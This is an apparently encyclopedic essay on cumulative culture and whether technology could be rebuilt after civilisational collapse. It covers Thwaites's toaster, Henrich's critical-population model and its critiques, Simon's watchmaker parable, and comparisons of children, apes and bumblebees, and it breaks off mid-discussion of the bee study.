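# Cumulative technology as the source of human capability, and the difficulty of rebuilding it after collapse

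## The claim and the terms it uses

Cumulative technology is the stock of tools, techniques and know-how that each generation inherits, adds to and passes on. Many anthropologists and psychologists hold that this stock, more than individual intelligence, explains why humans can live in the Arctic, cure infections and fly. Writers on global catastrophe worry that if a disaster destroyed much of it, the survivors might take a very long time to rebuild it, or never manage to.

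An electric toaster shows how many materials and industries an ordinary object can depend on. The British designer Thomas Thwaites bought the cheapest one he could find, for £3.94, and tried to make a copy from raw materials. He took it apart and counted 157 parts, or 404 if he broke every component down as far as it would go (Thwaites, 2011, *The Toaster Project*). He estimated that it contained at least 38 materials: seventeen metals, eighteen plastics, two minerals and a damp papery rubber he couldn't identify. Each material has its own supply chain. Making steel takes an iron mine, a furnace, fuel and someone who can run the furnace, and making plastic takes crude oil and a refinery. The mine, furnace and refinery also need steel, plastic and wire.

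Thwaites cut the list to steel, mica, plastic, copper and nickel. In an account quoted by Marketplace (2009), he says he first tried to make iron using a chimney pot, some hair-dryers and a leaf blower, but the metal was too impure. The finished toaster cost £1,187.54 and took nine months and 1,900 miles of travel. On the project's web page, Thwaites (2010) says that the heating element melted when he plugged it in. He also admits to cheating by riding trains and reading Wikipedia, and he came to think that nobody makes anything "from scratch". The economic writer Leonard Read had made a similar point about a simpler object in *I, Pencil*, arguing that no single person knows how to make a pencil.

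All this evidence is about individuals, so it doesn't show what a town of several thousand people could do with a decade to spare. Thwaites was one designer with no training in metallurgy, and he thought a few more tries would probably have given him usable iron.

### Two claims that can come apart

The argument has two parts, which are easy to run together:

- The accumulation claim: human power comes mainly from technology and know-how stacked up over generations, and only secondarily from what individual minds can do.
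- The rebuilding claim: people can lose such a stack, and may find it hard to rebuild.

The claim that human capability comes from accumulated technology does not by itself imply that rebuilding after a catastrophe would be hard. Both claims look plausible because no one person can make a toaster. But the accumulation claim is about how people first developed know-how, when nobody knew what they were working towards. Survivors of a catastrophe would have a different starting point, and how far ahead they would be depends on what they kept.

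They might keep books. David Crowley's foreword to *The Toaster Project* names *De re metallica*, a sixteenth-century treatise, as Thwaites's most effective guide to smelting iron, so a text can preserve a technique for more than four centuries, though it may not preserve all of it. Tacit knowledge is skill that people pass on by practice and contact and never fully capture in writing, such as how a furnace should look and sound when it is running well. Thwaites's first smelt followed a fifteenth-century method and failed, and he thought he needed more practice.

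Survivors might also keep machines, which they could run until they broke and then take apart to copy, as Thwaites did with his toaster. They might keep crops and livestock. Wheat took thousands of years of selection to produce, but a farmer with seed doesn't have to repeat it. Survivors would also know that certain things are possible, which would spare them much blind search. It is uncertain how much this knowledge would help. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) recounts that the Polar Inuit of Greenland remembered kayaks and bows for some forty years without being able to remake them.

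The rebuilding claim does not depend on the accumulation claim either. Even people who could rediscover any technique in an afternoon could fail to rebuild for lack of materials, which is why the astronomer Fred Hoyle called high technology a "one-shot affair" for any planet. They could also run out of time. In a reply to readers of his web page, Thwaites described a friend's story about someone who has all the knowledge and skill needed to make a smartphone and is limited only by how fast one person can move. Thwaites doubted that a lifetime would be enough.

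The claims are still connected. Vinicius, Rizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural evolution, social ratcheting and the evolution of human division of labour*, describe cultural products so complex that "naive individuals" are very unlikely to recreate them from scratch. They also describe social ratcheting, in which people specialise so far that they can no longer do without one another. Their evidence comes from simulations, but the idea fits the toaster well. A society of specialists can lose a technique by losing a few people, even when most of the population survives. Survivors with libraries and half-working machines would not be naive, though, and we can't infer from the accumulation claim how much that would help them.

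### Cumulative culture, the ratchet and the collective brain

Social learning means acquiring a skill or belief from other individuals instead of working it out alone. Many animals do it. Cumulative culture is the narrower case in which socially learned know-how improves over generations until no individual could have invented it alone.

Researchers define cumulative culture differently. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, criticise the "multiple and often ambiguous definitions" and propose a core set of criteria. Derex (2021), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, lists them: someone changes a behaviour, others pick up the change by social learning, performance improves, and the sequence repeats. Some non-human species may meet these criteria. Mesoudi and Thornton's extended criteria, which so far only humans meet,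 include recombining existing traits and building traits that depend on other traits to function. The accumulation claim needs this richer kind of culture, because a technology such as a toaster consists almost entirely of recombined earlier technologies that depend on others to work.

Derex also distinguishes two ways people improve technology. They can get better at using a natural phenomenon they already exploit, as when bowyers refine a bow, or they can start to exploit a new one. Derex credits the second process with the unmatched diversity and complexity of human culture. If that is right, survivors who know that electricity exists and roughly how to generate it would not have to repeat one of the slowest parts of the original development.

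The ratchet effect is the tendency of a useful improvement to persist once others have learned it, so that the next improvement builds on it. The name comes from the mechanical ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way. The metaphor is a little too strong, because know-how can be lost. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Derex defines cultural loss as the disappearance of adaptive knowledge, skills or technologies. He says it happens when populations become too small or isolated, or when people lose the chance to learn from those who have the knowledge. In the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's mathematical model of the process, a skill of a given difficulty declines when the number of connected learners is below a threshold, called the critical population size.

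Henrich uses the term "collective brain" for a connected population whose members together invent, keep and pass on more know-how than any of them could alone. *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports that members of a BaYaka population in the Congo knew 32 medicinal plants between them, but no individual knew the full set. A count of survivors therefore won't show how much know-how has survived, because that depends on which people are left and whether they are in touch with each other.

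Derex traces the idea behind these terms to Bernard Mandeville, the Anglo-Dutch doctor and writer whose *The Fable of the Bees* appeared in 1714. Mandeville credited time and collective effort with much that people attribute to genius. In a passage of 1723, which Liberty Fund reprints in *Mandeville on the social cooperation*, he traces a piece of scarlet cloth back to the spinners, weavers and dyers, the millwrights and chemists behind their tools, and voyages across "vast Seas". Mathematical theories of how cultural traits spread and change came much later, from Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman in 1981 and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson in 1985. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues introduced the term cumulative culture in 1993 to explain why human repertoires had grown so much more complex than those of other animals. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich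 argued to a wide readership that humans owe their dominance to collective brains and not to innate intelligence.

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, who support the claim, acknowledge in *The cultural evolution of technology* that for most of prehistory human artefacts were not obviously more complex than things made by animals without cultural learning. In their account, the early advantage of culture was that people could produce tools suited to a new place far faster than natural selection could.

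### Cognitive niche or cultural niche

The main rival to the accumulation claim puts individual reasoning first. John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed the term cognitive niche in 1987, and Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker, among others, developed the idea. Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, starts from the fact that almost everything an animal eats, except fruit, is part of another organism that has evolved to protect itself. Plants evolve poisons, prey evolve speed or armour, and the animals that eat them evolve countermeasures. This takes many generations, but humans can reason about cause and effect, so they can devise a trap or a way to remove a poison within a single lifetime, faster than the prey can evolve a defence. The niche also includes cooperation and language, and these two abilities and causal reasoning each make the others more valuable.

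Pinker illustrates this with the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of Yanomamö hunters pursuing an armadillo. They recognised an occupied burrow by the insects around its mouth, filled it with smoke and sealed the other exits. After they had dug several holes without finding the animal, one man pushed a knotted vine down the tunnel and twirled it, while the others listened for the knot and dug where they heard it. The method clearly took reasoning, but Pinker says that the hunters had inherited some of this know-how and improvised the rest, so the case can't show which mattered more.

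Boyd and colleagues call their alternative the cultural niche. They argue that people may be smarter than other animals, but nobody is smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. Their main example is an Arctic winter. Progress needs much less insight than Pinker supposes. If your uncle's bow shoots farther than yours, you might copy its greater thickness, slighter taper and different sinew plait. Only the plait makes a difference, but your bow improves without your understanding why.

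The two camps also disagree about what social learning is for. Tooby, Cosmides and their co-author Clark Barrett treat it as a way to spread the effort of an invention over everyone who uses it. Boyd and colleagues reply that saving effort alone would leave a population no better adapted. Imitators would multiply until many were copying outdated behaviour, and copying would then bring no more benefit than learning for oneself. They argue that for a population to become better adapted, social learning must also help it produce better solutions, for instance by letting small improvements accumulate.

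One way to test the positions against each other is to look at how well people understand their own techniques. Users should generally know why a technique works if improvisers invent techniques and share their reasons, but often won't if techniques accumulate by selective copying. Boyd and colleagues point to food taboos in Fiji that keep pregnant women away from toxic fish. Women in the same communities share the taboos but explain them in quite different ways. *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success* (Collins 2016), a review of Henrich's book, retells the case of manioc, a root that can cause cyanide poisoning. South American groups grate, wash and boil it, and leave it to stand. The Portuguese took the plant to West Africa without the procedure, and hundreds of years of poisoning followed.

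These cases show that a good practice can persist without understanding, but they are weaker evidence that most practices do. Manioc poisoning takes years to appear, so its cause is hard to work out by reasoning, whereas the faults of a badly made bow show at once. Derex, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, treats it as an open question whether cumulative culture depends on causal reasoning or merely benefits from it. Collins also questions Henrich's idea that people are smart because they have inherited so many mental tools. Small-scale societies may use 3,000 to 5,000 words, while a typical American 17-year-old knows 40,000 to 60,000. If culture shaped the brain to hold what culture had to offer, it is unclear why the brain had so much spare capacity.

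The two sides agree on more than their labels suggest. Boyd and colleagues think it likely that the average human is smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds. They deny only that this is enough to explain human success. Pinker grants that language lets people build on one another's discoveries, and he credits the Inuit settlement of the far north much more to parkas, kayaks and harpoons than to changes in the body. He calls it "superfluous" to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining how human mental mechanisms evolved. A reader could accept that and still accept the accumulation claim, which is about where human power comes from now.

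The two views differ on how much survivors could improvise when rebuilding. If Pinker is right, a group that lost a technique would have a fair chance of working it out again by reasoning. If the other view is right, the group would need an unbroken line of people to copy, or many generations of trial and error. Neither view fits modern survivors neatly, because industrial societies, unlike foragers, have written down a great deal about why their techniques work.

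### Collapse, recovery and three depths of loss

Collapse means a large and lasting loss of the organisation, industry and technology that support present-day civilisation, in which some people survive. Recovery means a return to roughly mid-twentieth-century industrial technology, though some authors use a different threshold. Rebootstrapping is the technical part of recovery, in which people rebuild complex technology step by step without the tools normally used to make it. A production system's closure is the share of its own parts, tools and materials that it can make for itself. Rebootstrapping is harder the lower the closure, which was close to zero in Thwaites's workshop.

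An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity or permanently destroys its long-term potential. A collapse from which humanity never recovered might qualify, but one followed by recovery would not, even though it would be a horror on an enormous scale.

"Collapse" covers very different situations, and it helps to separate them by what has gone:

- Loss of states and trade. Governments fall and long-distance exchange stops, but people still farm, and many workshops, power stations and skilled workers are still there. The main task is to reconnect them before the machines wear out and the workers die.
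- Loss of industry. Nobody can make steel, fertiliser or electricity in quantity. People farm with hand tools and animals, surrounded by scrap metal, ruins and whatever books they have saved. This is where rebootstrapping begins in earnest.
- Loss of agriculture. Survivors live by foraging, because they have lost their crops and livestock, the skill to raise them or a climate in which they will grow. Foraging feeds far fewer people on the same land, so the collective brain shrinks as well.

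A deeper collapse doesn't always include the shallower ones. States flourished for thousands of years without industry, so a world that lost its factories could still have states. The distinction between depths is useful mainly because we may learn little about one from evidence about another. Many societies have lived through the fall of a state while their neighbours carried on farming and trading, but none has had to rebuild industry after the whole world lost it.

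## Mathematical models of how technology accumulates and is lost

Researchers have built two main kinds of mathematical model of how technology grows and shrinks. They use copying models, in which people learn skills from each other imperfectly, to work out how many people it takes to keep a skill going. They use building-block models, in which every new device is a combination of older ones, to work out how people arrive at complicated devices. Anthropologists built most of the copying models to explain prehistory, so these models apply only loosely to the survivors of an industrial collapse, but they are still informative.

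### Copying with losses

Henrich (2004) developed the best-known copying model, in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, to explain why the Tasmanian toolkit shrank after rising seas cut the island off from Australia. The model follows one skill, such as arrow-making, among N learners. It represents each learner's skill as a single number, with z̄ as the average.

1. Every learner finds the most skilled person and tries to copy them.
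2. Most copies are worse than the original. The most common result falls short of the expert's skill by an amount α, which is large for skills that are hard to pick up.
3. Luck, error and experiment spread the results out by an amount β, so now and then a learner ends up better than the expert.
4. The learners become the new population, and the next generation copies the best of them.

Henrich draws the results from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side, which keeps the algebra short. The average of a Gumbel distribution lies 0.577β above its peak. The best of N people drawn from it is, on average, β ln N better than the average person, where ln is the natural logarithm. So by copying the best person, the population gains β ln N. By copying badly, it loses α − 0.577β. The change in average skill over one generation is the difference between the two:

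Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Setting the change to zero gives the critical population size, the number of learners at which the skill just holds steady:

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

N* depends only on the ratio of α to β. If the ratio is 7, N* is exp(6.423), or about 620 people. If the skill is twice as hard to copy and the spread stays the same, the ratio is 14 and N* is about 675,000, more than a thousand times as many learners.

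The number climbs so fast because progress in the model depends on rare lucky copies. Each learner has about one chance in 1,100 of beating the expert when the ratio is 7, and about one in 1.2 million when it is 14. A wide spread of results helps for the same reason, since if everybody made the same mistakes, there would be nobody better to copy next time.

The table applies the equation to a fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000, an example Henrich also uses. The ratios are invented.

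| Difficulty (α/β) | Chance that one learner beats the expert | Critical population size | Change per generation, 4,000 learners | Change per generation, 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 150 | 83 | +3.9β | +2.5β |
| 7 | 1 in 1,100 | 620 | +1.9β | +0.5β |
| 8.5 | 1 in 4,900 | 2,800 | +0.4β | −1.0β |
| 14 | 1 in 1.2 million | 675,000 | −5.1β | −6.5β |

The fall in numbers reduces every skill's improvement per generation by the same amount, about 1.4β. The easy skills still improve, but more slowly. The skill with a ratio of 8.5, which was barely improving before, now decays. Complex skills are therefore lost first, and a population can get better at some crafts while it forgets others. A decaying skill needn't vanish, because people may make do with cruder versions that are easier to copy until they reach one that their population can sustain.

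In this model, a small population can't keep a skill by reinventing it. A gifted person may work out a better method, but the people who copy it lose most of the improvement, and there are too few of them for a lucky copy to make up the loss. Henrich points out that people could reinvent a technique repeatedly without leaving any trace for archaeologists. If that is right, restoring a lost craft would require plenty of capable students as well as the clever improvisers in Pinker's account of human success.

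N is also much smaller than the total population. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians, excludes children, assumes that men and women learned different crafts, and arrives at 1,000 learners, or 800 if the elderly are also excluded. But N can be larger than any one band or village if people regularly meet and learn from their neighbours.

### Changing the assumptions

Henrich assumes a Gumbel distribution and assumes that everyone can find and copy the best person. Both assumptions are strong, and *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen 2012) tests what happens without them.

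Statisticians typically use Gumbel distributions for extremes such as floods and hurricanes. Vaesen grants that one might suit a mixed group of novices and a grandmaster, but finds it less natural for a community's adult archers, the people the next generation learns from. If their skill follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) instead, the best person in a large group stands out less, and population size matters less. With the same variance, the fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000 lowers skill per generation by only about a third as much as it does under the Gumbel distribution. Population size still has an effect, but it takes a larger fall in numbers to explain a given loss of skill.

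Henrich's assumption that everybody learns from the best teacher makes his explanation of loss more convincing, because a skill that decays even then would decay faster if people chose badly. In 2009, Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas adapted his model to explain the spread of art, ornaments and better tools in the late Ice Age, which they put down to growing populations. In their simulation, children learn from a parent and then get a chance to learn from a more skilled adult, and they are more likely to choose adults with greater skill. This preference makes it easier for skills to improve, so building it into the model makes their explanation of a gain less convincing.

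Vaesen reran the simulation by Powell and colleagues with less discerning learners. Population size made almost no difference when learners chose the second teacher at random, except in very small populations, and no difference when they preferred typical people. Even under the original rule, 1,000 people could sustain little more than 250 could. Henrich's account of loss therefore mostly held up, but Powell and colleagues' account of gain did not. Survivors rebuilding an industry would be trying to gain skills, so the critical population size, N*, is closer to a minimum number of learners than to a number that would guarantee recovery.

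Henrich also considers what happens if learners copy their parents part of the time. In his equation this slows all change but does not change N*. But the equation assumes that parents pass on their skill without loss. If children copied their parents as badly as everyone else copies the expert, the population would have to be larger for skill to accumulate.

Other modellers have added factors that Henrich left out, such as need. Vegvari and Foley (2014), in *High Selection Pressure Promotes Increase in Cumulative Adaptive Culture*, simulated foragers who could acquire up to ten food-getting traits. When a gain in skill brought in a lot more food, isolated groups of about 25 people ended up with 3.2 traits each. When it brought in very little, isolated groups of nearly 200 had only 2.1. This suggests that small groups can accumulate know-how if it brings in enough extra food. However, the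 model partly builds in this result by assuming that foragers learn or invent only when they are short of food. In real life, desperate people may have no time to experiment.

Contact between groups made a larger difference. At the same high reward for skill, groups that could learn from their neighbours held about seven traits instead of three, although the groups were also larger. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers*, a simulation of African foragers, also suggests that contact helps. Population size correlated only modestly with cultural complexity (between 0.27 and 0.47), but camps could keep useful traits through bad climates if they adopted ideas from distant camps at least as fast as they lost them. If this also holds in a collapse, ten towns whose people visit each other might keep more know-how than ten isolated towns with the same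 total population.

### What counts as complex

In Henrich's model, a complex skill is one that people copy badly. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (2014), Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes instead tried a definition from the American social scientist Herbert Simon. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Simon called a system complex if it has many parts that "interact in a nonsimple way", so that it is hard to work out how the whole behaves even if you know the parts.

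In the simulation by Querbes and colleagues, a technique is a sequence of steps, each of which a person can do in one of two ways. How well a step works depends on how the person does that step and some of the others, so improving one step can worsen another. In their worked example, a change to the third step raises its value from 0.3 to 0.6 but lowers the value of the first from 0.7 to 0.3, making the technique worse overall. The simulation runs populations of different sizes for 100 generations, in which people copy such techniques with a small chance of error at every step.

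When the steps of a technique were largely independent, populations of 500 did better than populations of 10, much as Henrich would expect. This advantage disappeared as the steps became more interdependent. With 50 steps that each depended on 30 others, and a 1% chance of error per step, average skill improved no more reliably in a population of 10,000 than in one of 10. The large populations still produced better individuals, but they didn't stand out enough for learners to pick them reliably, and copying errors degraded their techniques. A learner copying all 50 steps had a 39.5% chance of getting at least one wrong, and one mistake could disrupt many other steps. When every learner could identify the single best person, population size mattered again in most cases.

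This limits Henrich's result, but small groups catch up with large ones here because no group can retain a technique whose steps are so interdependent. The case is also extreme, since every step depends on most of the others in no particular pattern, and nobody can improve one part separately. Simon thought that complex systems often consist of subsystems inside subsystems. A bow is like this to some extent, because an archer can replace the string without redesigning the arrows. Querbes and colleagues adopted Simon's definition without that structure.

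*Complexity and technological evolution* (Vaesen and Houkes, 2017) lists nine definitions of complexity, including the number of parts in a tool, the number of tools in a kit and the length of the shortest description of an object. Different definitions can give different results for the same machine. An automatic gearbox, for example, has more parts than a manual one but is simpler to use. In 1986, the British firm W&T Avery replaced a shop scale it had introduced in 1983 with one that did the same job with far fewer components.

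Vaesen and Houkes also argue that there is too little evidence to say whether technology in general becomes more complex. European recipes and patents have become more complicated by some measures, but the evidence from software is mixed. At a cave on the Indonesian island of Flores, the typical number of blows it took to make a stone tool stayed the same for about 95,000 years. The lack of clear evidence for a general rise in complexity is a problem for models meant to explain one. It is less of a problem for the claim that technology accumulates, which only requires that much of today's technology is beyond what one person could invent. Vaesen and Houkes think the evidence for that claim is also weaker than people suppose, because it relies on stories of stranded explorers.

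For survivors, what matters is how hard a thing is to make with what they have, and the number of parts is a poor guide to that. A microchip, for example, counts as one component on an assembly line, however hard it is to make.

### From one craft to a whole industry

Models like these can show that a mechanism would work. If people choose good teachers but copy them with losses, for example, a shrinking population can lose its hardest skills. The models can't be used to work out how many people a steel industry needs, and some are not meant to be realistic. *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution, the descendant process* (2025) uses a rule for passing on traits that was chosen "for its mathematical appeal rather than for realism".

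One obstacle is that α and β are unknown for real crafts. Henrich hoped in 2004 that experimental archaeologists would estimate them. Rough estimates wouldn't be much use for difficult skills, because N* depends exponentially on α/β. If someone measured α/β as 14 and was off by 10%, the true threshold could be four times higher or lower than calculated.

An industry consists of thousands of skills, spread over people who do different jobs. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* models a population divided into guilds that share no tools, so each guild gains and loses know-how as a separate population of its size would. The paper concludes that specialisation might allow a more complex culture but also make it easier to lose. In Henrich's equation, a trade with 300 members in a country of ten million would then have an N of 300, which is enough only for skills with a ratio of up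 to about 6.3. Industrial trades presumably include harder skills than that, yet they survive, so either the equation fits them badly or something else keeps the quality of copying high.

Writing, drawings, measuring instruments and formal training would reduce α, but Henrich's model includes none of them. If good manuals brought a skill's ratio down from 14 to 10, the critical population size would fall from 675,000 to about 12,000. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that the quality of records and teaching could matter more than the number of survivors, at least once there are a few thousand.

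Researchers still use the idea of a threshold. *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability* (2026), a study of ancient northern South America, assumes one and predicts that, above it, new technologies arrive in clusters only if climate and population are stable. In volatile times, people would keep inventing, but clusters would be rare. If this is right, a recovering society would need a long period of stability as well as enough people.

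### The two watchmakers

Copying models start with a skill that somebody already has, so they don't explain how people arrive at a device with hundreds of parts when a half-finished one is useless. Simon addressed this problem with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Phone calls often interrupt both men. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and then joins ten larger units into a watch. Each watch takes him 111 small assemblies, and a phone call ruins only the one he is working on.

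Simon supposed that there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part, and estimated Hora's advantage from three ratios:

- Hora has to complete 111 times as many assemblies per watch.
- Tempus loses about 20 times as much work per interruption, roughly 100 parts against 5.
- Tempus finishes only about 44 of every million watches he starts, while Hora finishes nine out of ten assemblies, so Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts.

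Multiplying 1/111 by 20 and by 20,000 gives about 3,600, which Simon rounded to 4,000.

An exact calculation gives about half that. If each addition has a chance p of interruption, assembling n parts without a break takes an average of ((1 − p)^−n − 1)/p additions. For Tempus, with n = 1,000, this is about 2.3 million. For Hora, with n = 10, it is 10.57 per assembly, or about 1,170 for all 111. The ratio is just under 2,000. Simon's figure is too high because he counted five parts' worth of work for each of Hora's attempts. An interrupted attempt takes roughly that much, but most of Hora's attempts succeed, and those take ten. At a minute per part, Hora needs about 20 hours to make a watch, and Tempus would need more than four years of working day and night.

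Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often work is interrupted. With one interruption per 1,000 parts instead of one per 100, he is only about one and a half times as fast as Tempus. So stable intermediate stages matter most where work often fails or stops, as it surely would after a collapse.

Simon told the story to explain how complex organisms could evolve, and he warned against taking the number seriously. He thought his assumptions probably understated the advantage of building in stages. His main point was that the time needed to reach a complex form depends on how many stable forms lie along the way. In technology, a stable form could be something that people can use or sell before the rest of the machine exists, such as decent iron, which can be made into nails and sold long before anyone builds an engine.

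### Circuits made from simpler circuits

The economist W. Brian Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak turned a similar idea into a simulation in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004). They used logic circuits, which turn patterns of 0s and 1s into other patterns. The simulation began with one component, a NAND gate, which gives 0 only if both its inputs are 1. They also drew up a list of needs, from simple logical operations to adding two 8-digit binary numbers.

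At each step the computer wired a handful of existing circuits together at random. If the result met a need better than any earlier circuit, or did the same job with fewer components, the computer kept it, and later steps could use it as a single part.

The system produced simple circuits first, then more complicated ones. Within 250,000 steps it had circuits that could add 4-bit numbers. With a shorter list of needs, chosen to lead towards addition, it produced an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. Chance can't explain the 8-bit adder, because a circuit with 16 inputs and 9 outputs could perform any of more than 10^177,554 functions, and only one of them is addition.

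Arthur and Polak then removed an intermediate goal, the need for a "full adder", which is a small circuit that adds two digits and a carried digit. After a million steps the system had not found a way to add even 2-digit numbers. The final goal was still on the list, but nothing rewarded the parts that would have led to it. In *The Nature of Technology*, Arthur suggests that radar might likewise not have developed without radio and a need for radio communication.

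Even with stepping stones, the system often failed to reach goals that had no regular pattern. An adder is an easier target because a large one mostly repeats the design of a small one. How far real technology repeats simpler designs in this way is an open question, close to the one Querbes and colleagues raised about entangled techniques.

Unlike the simulated inventors, survivors with a textbook would not have to combine parts at random, and they could deliberately make a part that had no use yet. But they would face difficulties that the simulation leaves out. Simulated circuits take no work to copy, need no raw materials and never drop out of use because the last person who understood them has died. The simulated inventors also need no food. A hungry town might know that it needs a better furnace before it can make engines, but be unable to spare anyone for the years it would take to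 build one. Salvage could make this worse for a while, because people with plenty of scrap steel have little reason to buy bad iron from a beginner.

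## Experiments comparing people with other animals

If human capability comes mostly from know-how learned from others, people who had learned very little from others should be only modestly better than other apes at solving practical problems. Nobody can test this directly, because doing so would mean raising children to adulthood without language, teaching or tools. Psychologists have instead compared apes with young children, who have had less time to learn. Researchers have also looked for cumulative culture in other animals.

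### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, one of the most thorough comparisons, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward or using a stick to reach one, were about the physical world. The other six, such as following someone's gaze, were about other individuals.

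Herrmann and colleagues wanted to distinguish between two explanations of human abilities. If humans have better all-purpose brains, toddlers should beat apes on both kinds of task. If humans evolved mainly to be good at learning from each other, which the researchers call the cultural intelligence hypothesis, toddlers should at first be ahead only on the social tasks, then pull ahead on the others as they learn what other people know. The table gives the average share of correct responses.

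| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Cause and effect | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Working out what others see or intend | 65% | 40% | 36% |

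The children tied with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and did about twice as well on the social ones, as the cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts. But on the cause-and-effect tasks, they tied only on average. Chimpanzees were much better at using the stick (74% against 23%), while children were better at working out where a reward was from a noise (85% against 61%) or a shape (83% against 68%). Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the special human ability might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would fit Pinker's view that causal reasoning is central to human success.

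About two-thirds of the gap between children's and chimpanzees' scores on the social tasks comes from one task, in which an experimenter demonstrated how to solve a simple problem. Without it, the children would have averaged about 69% on the social tasks and the chimpanzees about 49%. The claim that human capability comes from accumulated technology depends most on people's ability to learn from demonstrations, so the large difference on this task gives the claim some support, although each participant had only three trials.

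The battery may also be too coarse to measure physical reasoning well. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave it to 18 macaques and baboons in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, and the monkeys scored much like the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. If tests like these can't distinguish chimpanzees from baboons, then similar scores for chimpanzees and toddlers are weaker evidence that the two have similar physical reasoning.

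Toddlers are poor stand-ins for untaught adults. The children had been talking for about a year, so they had learned something from others. They also had most of their growing up ahead of them, whereas the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. An untaught adult might reason far better than a toddler because the adult's brain is more mature. Herrmann and colleagues predict that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills, but they had no way to test this.

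The apes weren't typical either, since they lived in sanctuaries and had grown up in close contact with people. This could have made them better or worse at these tasks than wild apes. People ran all the tests, but the apes were bolder than the children with new people and objects, so shyness probably doesn't explain the apes' low social scores.

### A puzzle box with three stages

In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) tested directly for accumulation. They built a puzzle box with three stages, each of which depended on the one before. Sliding a door uncovered a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide further still, to the best one. The rewards were carrot, apple and grapes for chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys, and increasingly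 large and attractive stickers for children.

The researchers gave the box to eight groups of three- and four-year-olds, 35 children in all. After two and a half hours, 15 of them had reached the third stage. Only one of 33 chimpanzees did so in 30 hours, and no capuchin did in 53. In four more groups of chimpanzees, the researchers trained one female to complete all three stages, but this didn't help the others much.

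The children gave each other instructions 23 times, such as telling another child which button to push, and handed over 215 stickers they had won, while no chimpanzee or monkey voluntarily gave food away. All 15 children who reached the third stage had been taught, had received gifts or had mostly copied what they saw others do, and the 11 children without any of this support did not get that far. Dean and colleagues concluded that cumulative culture depends on teaching, imitation and generosity.

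Dean and colleagues hadn't tested children on their own. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues, 2020), which Dean co-authored, did so with the same box. Each of 35 children had up to 20 minutes with the box and an experimenter who offered encouragement but no help. Nine reached the third stage, so young children don't need teaching, copying or gifts to solve it. Children in groups still did better on average, but mainly because more of them got started, and company may have made them keener to try. Nineteen of the lone children never solved the first stage, compared with eight of those in groups.

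A quarter of the children tested alone solved in 20 minutes a task that one chimpanzee in 33 solved in 30 hours. This suggests a difference between individual minds, which social learning would not fully explain. But the children's success may partly reflect earlier learning rather than untaught ability, because English preschoolers grow up surrounded by doors, buttons and dials.

Preschoolers may not be able to build on one another's know-how. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* reports that they did not do so in an open-ended building task. If that is typical, comparing preschoolers with apes can show which learn better from others, but not how human culture accumulates.

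### Skills that animals learn but do not invent

The failures of Dean's chimpanzees and monkeys fitted a common view that only humans can learn skills from each other that none of them could work out alone. Two studies published on the same day in March 2024 challenged this view.

In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) gave bees a box that took two steps to open. A bee had to push a blue tab aside, which brought no reward, before it could push a red tab that turned the lid and uncovered sugar solution. The researchers first gave closed boxes to three colonies with no demonstrator for three hours a day, two colonies for 12 days and the third for 24. No bee opened a box. Bees being trained as demonstrators would not push the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward under it. Fifteen untrained bees then foraged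 alongside trained ones for at most about 13 hours. Five of them learned to open the box without getting a reward for the first step.

All five bees that learned the task had followed demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately learned it. Bridges and colleagues suggest that squeezing almost merged the two steps into one, and that a bee following close behind would have squeezed through too, without imitating anything. The task these bees learned may therefore have been easier than the one that the other colonies failed to learn.

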